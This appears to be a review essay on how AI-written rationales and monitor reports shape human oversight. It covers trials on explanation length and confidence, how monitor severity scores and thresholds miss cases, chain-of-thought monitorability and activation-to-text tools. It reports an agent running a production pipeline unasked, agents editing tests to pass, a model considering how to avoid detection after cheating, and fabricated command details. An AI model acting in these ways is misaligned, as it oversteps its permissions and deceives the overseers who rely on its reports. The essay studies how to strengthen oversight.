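With short rationales, the person accepts 60 percent of the right verdicts and 40 percent of the wrong ones. With long rationales, the person accepts 80 percent and 60 percent, so the gap is still 20 points. The long rationales raise the number of correct decisions from 60 to 68 only because the person accepts more verdicts and most verdicts are right. Accepting all 100 without reading anything would have produced 70 correct decisions. If only 30 of the verdicts had been right, the same acceptance rates would have reduced the number of correct decisions from 60 with short rationales to 52 with long ones.

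When a trial reports only overall accuracy, readers can therefore mistake extra trust for better checking. To separate the two, the trial has to include some wrong verdicts and report how people responded to them.

### How padding changes ratings of a review

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) describe a randomised trial of review length at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. They took one review of each of ten papers and lengthened it by hand without adding information. For example, they repeated the summary under other headings, wrote out the multiple-choice answers in full and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words. Then 458 evaluators who had reviewed or overseen reviews for the conference each rated either the original or the padded version of one review.

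The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale of overall quality. On the four narrower criteria, each scored from −2 to 2, padding raised scores by 0.83 for coverage, 0.37 for constructiveness, 0.31 for substantiation and 0.25 for understanding of the paper. Coverage measured whether a review dealt with all the required aspects, so evaluators gave reviews credit for breadth when the padding only repeated existing content.

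In the AAAI survey, AI reviews scored 0.48 points higher than human ones for thoroughness, also on a scale from −2 to 2. Padding alone raised the coverage score in Goldberg and colleagues' study by more than that, so length could account for much of the AI reviews' advantage. However, their padding nearly tripled the length of the reviews, and the two surveys used different questions.

Padding a review raised the scores given by the 124 meta-reviewers, who manage the reviewing of several papers, by 0.39 points and those given by the 334 ordinary reviewers by 0.58, but the groups were too small to show that meta-reviewers are really less affected. The trial measured how good people thought a review was, not whether they could find a false criticism in it, which might be harder in a longer text.

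Ratings of critiques also depend on whether the reader likes the verdict. In a separate analysis, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews 1.4 points lower when they recommended rejecting the author's paper than when they recommended accepting it, after adjusting for length and quality. This difference is more than twice the effect of padding. If a company asks programmers how satisfied they are with an AI reviewer, their answers may therefore depend more on how often it approves their code than on how often it is right.

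An automatic measure that researchers validate against human ratings can inherit people's preference for length. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to rate how well the evidence in a peer review supports its claims, then multiplies the result by the review's word count. On 50 reviews, the measure's Spearman correlation with human ratings of substantiation was 0.69 before the multiplication and 0.82 after it. Word count alone reached 0.77. On a second set of 509 reviews, which people had rated for objectivity, word count alone correlated better with the ratings than the full measure did (0.33 against 0.27). These correlations alone don't prove a bias, but padding raised substantiation scores in the NeurIPS trial, so some of the measure's agreement with human ratings probably arises because both score padded reviews higher.

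### Longer explanations and more confident wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much people trusted a model's answers separately from how well they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They showed 179 people answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The accompanying text came in three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

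Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. Longer explanations did not make people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The study measured this by AUC, the chance that a person gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference by about four to one.

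These participants could do little to check what they read. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose answers themselves, and 82 percent of their choices matched the model's. When they chose differently, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. The result is therefore most relevant to readers who can't verify a rationale independently. A programmer reading a critique of code they can run has a better way to test it than judging how convincing it sounds.

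Steyvers and colleagues also varied the tone by telling the model to say that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Each step towards more certain wording made people more confident. The researchers assigned the wording regardless of how confident the model was, so in this part of the experiment the tone did not indicate whether the answer was correct.

To see whether informative wording might help, the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the probability the model had assigned to its own answer. In these cases, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a separate group that had seen the models' default explanations. With default explanations, people's AUC on this task was about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The models'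 probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong that the default explanations did not convey.

This benefit comes from a simulation, since no participant saw a series of answers whose wording was consistently reliable. The instruction to sound unsure could also change the argument. When told to express low confidence about a collision in which two carts stick together, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might not move in the same direction. A reader could lose confidence because of either the bad reason or the uncertain tone. The nine-word versions avoid this problem because they contain no argument.

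### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) showed the danger of a persuasive explanation for a wrong verdict by comparing ChatGPT with a search engine as an aid to fact-checking. Eighty people in five groups judged claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third also saw a paragraph with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. ChatGPT's verdicts were correct for 78 percent of the claims.

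The passages raised overall accuracy from 59 percent to 73 percent, and the explanations raised it to 74 percent. Checking a claim took 1.01 minutes with the explanations and 2.53 minutes with the passages. The results differ when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT was right.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right (%) | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 49 |
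| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed a problem.

Explanations save time, but people who use them catch fewer of ChatGPT's errors. For 100 claims with ChatGPT's error rate, a person using explanations would need about 101 minutes and would avoid 8 of ChatGPT's 22 errors. A person using the passages would need 253 minutes and avoid 12, but would get about six fewer of the other 78 claims right, so both would make about the same number of correct decisions. The choice depends on whether it is worse to miss ChatGPT's errors or to reject its correct answers. If ChatGPT had been right less than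 about 70 percent of the time, the passages would have produced more correct decisions.

People who saw both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, which was no faster than with the passages alone. They also weren't statistically significantly more accurate overall. When ChatGPT was wrong, their accuracy was 11 points lower than with the passages alone.

Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. This removed most of the harm from wrong explanations, but people could no longer simply follow ChatGPT when it was right. A model can also make up facts to support the side it has to argue. For example, given the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, ChatGPT repeated that ranking when arguing for the claim and correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. Some readers believed the false claim.

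*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a better result for a related format, which lists points for and against a single answer. People were about as accurate with it as with a summary of the model's reasoning, but they accepted fewer wrong answers. People who thought they could solve the problem with more time still accepted 35.7 percent of the wrong answers, and people who said they knew the answer immediately accepted 28.6 percent. The people who said they knew immediately were most accurate when they saw the solution without an explanation.

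### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of explanations and source links separately. Each of 308 people answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which answered half of them correctly. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

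| Theta's response | Accuracy when Theta was right (%) | Accuracy when Theta was wrong (%) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Minutes when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 | 4.92 | 0.89 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 5.47 | 1.05 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 5.43 | 1.39 |
| With both | 79.9 | 23.1 | 5.61 | 1.44 |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether Theta's answer was right or wrong. Agreement rose by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones, but the study doesn't report the difference between these increases as statistically significant. People rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7.

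Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowering agreement with wrong answers by 10.0. But when Theta was wrong, people who saw sources were more confident than people who saw only the answer.

Overall accuracy again depends on how often the assistant is right. At the rates in the table, people are more accurate with an explanation alone than with sources alone only if the assistant is right more than about 75 percent of the time. This is close to the 70 percent threshold for explanations and passages in the study by Si and colleagues. Both thresholds are rough, and both give a missed error the same weight as a rejected right answer. A reviewer of safety-critical code would need a much more accurate assistant to justify preferring explanations.

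Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were. The links were also real and mostly accurate, whereas invented or irrelevant links could make a wrong verdict seem more credible without helping anyone catch it.

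Links may help less when a judge scores something subjective. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people which of two AI responses they trusted more, first without an explanation and then with one. Citing sources increased trust more than any other kind of explanation on factual or technical questions, but people largely ignored sources on subjective ones. Their trust also did not always match the quality of the response. A judge of writing quality would probably have to quote the text it is judging rather than link to sources.

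Contradictions also helped people notice errors. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer in 69.7 percent of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and in 83.3 percent when it did not. Si and colleagues similarly found that people who had seen only ChatGPT's explanation most often cited self-contradiction as their reason for rejecting a wrong one.

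Longer rationales may therefore have one advantage, because readers can check the figures that a model writes down. However, the contradictory explanations came from only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. More than two thirds of the responses still agreed with an explanation that contradicted itself within one paragraph. Readers would probably miss more contradictions if the figures were several pages apart.

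### More confidence with little gain in accuracy

An explanation can also make people overestimate how well they understand the model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a variation of the question. The first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

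People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question. In other cases, a plausible but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

These people were predicting a model's behaviour, not checking its verdicts, but the experiment shows a problem with using language models in place of human readers. When language models made the predictions, explanations raised average accuracy by about 15 points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. Some of this gain may have come from the models guessing more often, because they could decline to predict. Still, a rationale that makes a verdict more predictable to another model, as in the tests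 by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, may help a person much less.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

If readers tend to follow a stated verdict, an assistant could instead show them only the evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with people who checked single sentences from an AI system's answers. The researchers built a fact-checking model that works in five steps:

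1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for information about each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations from the search results.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim, and judges the claim.
5. It judges the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is accurate.

The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They measured the model's confidence as the share of valid outputs that matched the majority. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 valid outputs, the confidence would be 61 percent.

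The model was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of people without help was right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the model was right on only 60.5 percent and people were right on 71.3 percent. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the model raised total accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The researchers then tested whether the model could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared an unassisted group with nine groups that each got a different form of help, with about 72 people per group. Some people saw only the search results, and others also saw the selected quotations, which the study calls evidence. Other groups saw combinations of evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence. In a debate version, one output gave reasons the sentence was accurate and another gave reasons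 it was inaccurate.

Evidence without reasoning or judgments was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy. The table compares it with no help and with a fuller rationale. The study does not report accuracy with the fuller rationale when the model was wrong, but it can be estimated from the other figures at about 45 percent.

| Help | Accuracy when the model was right (%) | Accuracy when the model was wrong (%) | Overall (%) |
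|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, with reasoning and judgments | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

The fuller rationale increased agreement with the model by about 15 points when the model was right and about 16 points when it was wrong. Like the long rationales in the invented example, it raised trust without helping people tell when the model was right or wrong. With evidence alone, agreement rose by 8 points when the model was right and fell by 2.5 points when it was wrong, though the fall could be due to chance.

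People also relied too much on the model when they saw its overall judgment and confidence without any reasoning. Jain and colleagues found no significant over-reliance when they showed the judgment alone or no judgment at all. But the estimated harm from at least one of these formats was −0.343 log odds, close to the −0.356 for a judgment with a confidence score. The evidence against combining judgments with reasoning is much stronger.

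The debate did not lead to over-reliance, but it did not help either. Overall accuracy was 64.9 percent. People in this group had about twice as much text to read as those with the next longest form of help, so many may have stopped paying attention. The model had also not been trained to argue for a particular side.

Every form of help made people slower. They took longest with search results alone, probably because they had to find the relevant passage themselves. An AI assistant can therefore help by selecting quotations, even if it doesn't state its conclusion. A bonus for accurate ratings did not reduce over-reliance on the fuller rationale.

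In a follow-up experiment, the researchers collected enough ratings from people who had evidence to take a majority vote on each sentence. These people reached 84.5 percent accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3 percent on the full set. People handled 15 percent of the sentences, so a 13-point improvement in their accuracy raised overall accuracy by only 2 points.

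Part of that improvement probably came from practice. The follow-up was open to people who had taken part in earlier experiments, while the 89.3 percent figure came from the first round. When a more practised group later did the task without help, the combined system reached 90.3 percent, and adding evidence raised this only to 90.5 percent. The researchers also chose the 62 percent threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which may make the combined system look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

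*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that people benefited from AI answers mainly when the answers were right. People worked on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers improved their accuracy on the 46 questions it had got right, but not meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong. The paper interprets this as over-reliance, though by the standard that Jain and colleagues use, people would have to do worse than they did without help. Breaking each question into smaller tasks without showing the model's answers did not produce the same imbalance.

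### Practice, expertise and the order of reading

With practice, the people in the DeepMind study raised their unassisted accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 67.3 percent to 74.1 percent. In the later round, the evidence that had helped them as beginners no longer made a significant difference, and the complete output, with reasoning, judgments and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0 percent. A team that tests a report format on new reviewers may therefore choose one that makes experienced reviewers less accurate.

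Expertise does not prevent over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When a wrong AI suggestion appeared as a bare label, the tutors made the wrong decision 66.0 percent of the time and the online participants 75.5 percent of the time. When the suggestion came with a written explanation, the two groups did not differ significantly. This may mean that a fluent explanation cancels some of the benefit of expertise, although a comparison of this size could also miss a real difference.

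In a summary of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This suggests that a critique helps more when it names a line of code and an input that makes it fail than when it gives a general warning about weak error handling, which leaves the reader to find the fault.

The same summary distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem the advice did not mention. A detailed critique could cause readers to miss other problems by directing their attention to the faults it lists. The contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques fit this pattern, since they removed false claims but did not make the critiques more comprehensive, though they may also have had few bugs left to find.

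People find it hard to spot errors in AI work even when their task is to find them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked AI-written plans and drafts in five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Their feedback was generally less accurate on those three.

One way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. The 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) followed this order, emailing reviewers optional AI suggestions after they had submitted their reviews. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the organisers' randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews. The AI made suggestions on 43 percent of them, reviewers revised about a quarter, and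 the revised reviews were clearer and more informative.

The suggestions were about clarity, tone and detail, so the trial does not show whether reviewers would catch more errors if they formed their own opinion first. Forming an opinion first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole job before getting any help. A company could limit the extra time by having reviewers do this for only a random sample of cases, then comparing their verdicts with the AI's.

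### The missing test of persona

None of these trials tested whether an AI reviewer's persona changes how many errors people catch when its criticisms stay the same, and none varied the length of comments in AI code review. Steyvers and colleagues' experiment on confidence expressed in words comes closest to a test of persona, because an expert role could make a rationale sound more certain.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a related experiment in which people took a difficult quiz with a chatbot that mixed invented answers with correct ones. The experimenters studied how politeness affected sensitivity, which is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and response bias, which is how readily they accept any answer. These measures from signal detection theory correspond to discrimination and trust. A trial of personas would need the same two measures,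 although a quiz assistant is not a reviewer.

Interviews and surveys by Chen and colleagues suggest that a more authoritative reviewer would not always persuade people. ICLR reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their own judgment, even though the feedback emails named a conference chair as the sender. All the feedback came under the same name, so the study can't show how much the sender's authority mattered.

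A trial of personas would also have to control for length. The expert roles tested by Xiao and colleagues made answers much longer, and readers might trust a "senior engineer" more only because its answers are longer. An experimenter could write one list of true and false criticisms, then reword it in neutral, expert and friendly voices, keeping the word count the same. If the expert voice led people to accept more true criticisms but also just as many more false ones, it would have raised their trust without helping them judge which criticisms were true.

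## Scores and written reports from AI monitors

The people in these trials saw every answer they had to check, but a person who works with an AI monitor often sees only the cases it scores above a threshold. A well-reasoned report can't help that person if its score is too low for the case to be shown.

### From an agent's record to a human decision

A monitor handles a case like that of Apollo Research's coding agent, which ran the full production pipeline without being asked to, in five steps:

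1. It receives the record of the session, including the agent's messages, commands and results, and a rubric for one type of failure. In a long record the important command is harder to find, and the agent's own wording can make it look routine.
2. It writes a structured rationale. Some models also reason privately first.
3. It gives a severity score from 1 to 10.
4. A rule compares the score with a threshold, such as 7.
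5. If the score is high enough, a person reads the report and decides what to do. Only at this step can the length and tone of the report influence a human decision.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the agent had overstepped, but called it "minor excessive agency" because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. It scored the session 2. Anyone who read this report would have learned what the agent did and could have disagreed about how serious it was, but with a threshold of 7, nobody would have read it.

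### How a shift in severity changes the alerts

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 sessions a week. Of these, 900 have a true severity of 4 or lower, 40 are at 5, 30 at 6, 15 at 7, 10 at 8, 4 at 9 and 1 at 10. A person spends ten minutes on every session that the monitor scores 7 or higher.

| Monitor's scores | Sessions flagged | Severe sessions flagged (of 30) | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
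| One point too low | 15 | 15 | 2.5 hours |
| Correct | 30 | 30 | 5 hours |
| One point too high | 60 | 30 | 10 hours |

All three monitors rank the sessions in almost the same order, but one misses half the severe cases and another doubles the reviewer's work. A company that knew about the shift in scores could correct it by moving the threshold to 6 or 8.

A strict or lenient persona might cause such a shift, as it did for essay judges. Apollo compared models rather than personas, and no one appears to have published a test of how a persona changes a monitor's alerts.

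### Severe and lenient monitors

Apollo's 2,904 sessions covered five types of failure: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions and broader safety and security problems. All 16 models scored the same sessions, and some models consistently scored more severely than others. The table compares scores for the production pipeline session with those for a session in which an agent saved a website token to a configuration file and correctly noted that such tokens are public by design.

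| Monitor | Production pipeline (reference score 8) | Public token (reference score 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 gave both sessions a 2 and GPT-5.5 gave both a 7, so no threshold on either model's scores could separate the two. Apollo picked these examples to illustrate disagreement, so they are a poor guide to which monitor is best overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both, but Apollo recommends against using it as a single monitor.

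Over the whole set, the Claude models tended to give low scores. They often identified a violation but then discounted it because the work was local or internal, or because the agent had only planned the action. Opus 4.8 nevertheless ranked the sessions better than any other model, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored severely, often treating a violation as a production incident regardless of context. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted violations least, but even their scores were on average no higher than the reference scores, so a monitor that seems harsh compared with other monitors may be about right.

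Every monitor had a rubric that ran from no issue to catastrophic, irreversible harm. Apollo adjusted the rubrics so that a given score would mean comparable harm for a leaked password and a deleted database. Some models still scored more harshly than others, and because no model was tested without a rubric, the experiment can't show how much the rubrics reduced these differences. Accuracy also varied by type of failure. Most monitors were least accurate at scoring ignored instructions, and a single model's average error differed by up to about 0.9 points between types.

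Averaging several runs of the same monitor does little to correct its severity, because a consistent bias appears in every run. Averaging a lenient model with a severe one can cancel part of the error. GPT-5.5 alone had an average error of 0.90 points, which fell to 0.85 when Apollo averaged its scores with Opus 4.8's and to 0.82 when it also included Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These gains are modest and probably somewhat overstated, since Apollo chose the best combinations on the same sessions it used to measure them. Averaging two models from the same developer may help less, since the errors of some Claude models had correlations as high as 0.78.

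A company could instead correct a monitor's average error by adding a constant to its scores, as with the strict judges of essays. This works only if the error is similar across the scale, and Apollo found that models can score mild cases too high and severe ones too low. Suppose a monitor gives a 4 to sessions of severity 2 and a 6 to equally many sessions of severity 8. Its average error is zero, so the correction would change nothing, and the monitor would still miss every severe session at a threshold of 7.

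### Longer rationales and more thinking

The average length of a rationale in Apollo's tests ranged from about 1,100 characters for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to about 2,800 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Length had almost no correlation with a model's average error (−0.08) or with the quality of its ranking (0.11). Apollo concludes that longer rationales neither indicate nor cause better judgment.

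The second half of that conclusion is too strong. With only 16 models, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily appear as 0.11. The models also differ in many ways besides how much they write, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. A direct test would be to run one model on the same sessions with several word limits. Apollo did not do this, and it measured the accuracy of the scores rather than whether a person could use the reports. No study seems to have varied the length of a monitor's report while keeping its findings the same.

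Apollo tested private reasoning by running each model with its thinking mode on and off. Two Gemini models can't switch thinking off, so Apollo set it to the minimum instead. Thinking raised the Spearman correlation by 0.06 to 0.09 for the small models that benefited most. Most frontier models hardly changed. Opus 4.8 gained 0.012, and GPT-5.5's average error fell by 0.05 points for an extra 10 cents a session, or $100 for the company's 1,000 sessions.

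Apollo suggests that writing the structured rationale already let the monitors reason. The models usually stated a score 60 to 80 percent of the way through their output, so most of the text preceded the score and could have influenced it. But the small models also wrote structured rationales and still benefited from thinking, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether repeated audits give the same reasons

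A reviewer who reopens a case may run the monitor again and expect the same explanation. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested whether LLM judges repeat their reasons as well as their verdicts. Four judges answered yes-or-no questions about 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements. Each judge assessed each text 90 times, at a setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible.

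On average, the judges repeated their verdicts more than 99 percent of the time. To compare the reasons, a program extracted the main number, quotation or assertion from each justification and grouped the nearly identical ones. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group. If a judge reports 155 words in 36 of 90 runs and various other counts in the rest, its reasoning stability is 40 percent.

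| What the judge had to check | Reasoning stability (%) |
|---|---|
| The performance review has at most 200 words | 19.4 |
| The career statement is within its word limit | 29.8 |
| The career statement feels action-oriented | 35.2 |
| The performance review has a constructive tone | 70.9 |
| The performance review gives at least two project examples | 95.9 |
| The performance review includes a required phrase about growth | 99.2 |

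The word counts are the clearest failure. A text has only one correct count, so if the most common count appears in 19 percent of the runs, roughly 80 percent of the stated counts must be wrong. Reasons that change between runs are less worrying when several can be true at once. A judge might cite "transform" as an action-oriented word in one run and "lead" in the next, and both could be good evidence.

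Shergadwala suspects that the judges invented counts to justify verdicts they had already reached. But the output format listed the justification before the answer, so a simpler explanation is that the judges estimated badly. If a text has 150 words, guesses of 140 and 185 both lead to the correct verdict.

The stable verdicts are also weaker evidence of quality than they look, because the study did not check them against correct answers. On a question about headlines, the judges' agreement was 99.8 percent, but a version of kappa for repeated ratings was only 0.523. Shergadwala treats the low kappa as a side effect of the high pass rate. That is fair when measuring stability, but with such a high pass rate, the agreement is little evidence of whether the judges would notice a failure.

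Shergadwala recommends leaving counts and format checks to ordinary code. In a monitoring system, a program could count the files an agent deleted, and the monitor could assess whether the user had authorised the deletions.

### Long text to check and long reasoning to read

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) studied agents that invent details in the commands they send to other software. For example, a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, and the agent books one for a date it made up. A small external judge, Qwen3.5-4B, read the conversation and the command and reported any invented detail.

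The judge's errors had a correlation of 0.173 with the length of the command's contents, so length accounts for about 3 percent (0.173²) of the variation in errors. The judge didn't get steadily worse as commands grew longer. Its AUC for detecting invented details was 0.89 for the shortest quarter of commands, 0.93 and 0.97 for the middle two quarters, and 0.90 for the longest. It was 0.80 for the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 commands. Even the longest command had fewer than 900 characters, so the experiment is weak evidence about records of whole coding sessions.

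When a record is longer because the agent wrote out more of its reasoning, the extra text can give a monitor more evidence. Suppose an agent changes a failing test so that its code passes. The edit alone could be cheating or a legitimate correction. If the agent's reasoning includes the sentence "I can't fix the function, so I'll change the test", the monitor has evidence of cheating. Without such a sentence, the monitor could add three paragraphs to its report and still only be speculating about the motive. A longer report can only pass on more of the evidence the monitor already has, or make some up.

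More reasoning is useful only if the monitor can understand it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore separate coverage from legibility. Coverage is whether the written reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output, and legibility is whether a person can follow it. Ten pages of disorganised notes could score high on coverage and low on legibility.

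OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that models that reason longer tend to be easier to monitor. In almost all of its 24 test environments, monitors did substantially better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. A developer can therefore replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at high effort. The smaller model can be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it needs more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

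OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in the prompt. Monitors improved most when they could read the reasoning behind the reply. The reply alone helped less, which fits Young's finding that models often omit from their answers things they mention in their reasoning.

The size of these effects is uncertain. According to a 2026 LessWrong post on evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability, test results depend on both how openly a model reasons and how well the monitor reads that reasoning. The tests with hints also use only questions where the hint reliably changes the model's answer. In the post's hint tests on three DeepSeek models, between 3 and 24 percent of the questions qualified on average, and the qualifying questions differed from model to model.

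In some of OpenAI's coding tasks, a model counts as cheating if it passes tests that are supposed to be impossible. On one task with a limit of 96 characters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found an honest 93-character solution, so a monitor that correctly reported no cheating would have lost marks.

Newer models may also write down less of the reasoning that matters. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic is therefore putting more work into monitors that inspect a model's internal activations.

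### Turning internal activity into text

A person can't read activations directly, so some tools translate them into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to do this. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, which encourages the first to put useful information into the description.

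These descriptions have helped with audits. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that they showed Claude Mythos Preview thinking about how to avoid detection after it cheated on a training task. They also helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

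The training does not directly reward true descriptions, which is one reason for caution. If the first copy wrote "a ship is sinking" whenever the model was processing French, and the second copy learned this code, the second copy could reconstruct the activations very well from a false description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which a Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder started training from implausible descriptions. The trained autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as normal versions, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.

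Specific details in written reports need particular care. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) reports that most names in the descriptions of one Qwen model's activations were false. Adding a reward for factual accuracy made the descriptions more truthful and kept the information needed to reconstruct the activations, but the accuracy check recognised only exact matches.

There is only weak evidence that wordier descriptions contain more invented details. According to BestHub's *How Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Open the LLM Black Box*, descriptions can become verbose or repetitive late in training, and invented details become more common as training continues. Longer training could cause both problems separately. To test for a link, researchers would have to compare the share of false claims in short and long descriptions from the same stage of training.

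Other tools produce much less text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method that reads individual concepts from a model's activations and filters out spurious words. A list of words leaves less room for an invented story, but the reader has to work out how the words are related.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh built a critic that reads an agent's activations while the agent writes a command, then outputs a label of about two to five tokens, such as "ungrounded: date". In tests with Qwen3-4B, the critic's AUC was 0.966, compared with 0.915 for an external judge. With a Llama-based agent on unfamiliar tasks, the two were almost equally poor, at 0.649 and 0.630.

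The researchers then used the critic to block faulty commands, and told the agent either that it had hallucinated or which detail it had invented. Agents recovered from 37.0 percent of the blocks when the message named the detail and 23.9 percent when it did not. The same critic detected the errors in both conditions, so the difference came from the wording of the message. The agent could respond by asking the user for the missing date, but a person deciding whether to trust the alert would also need to see the conversation.
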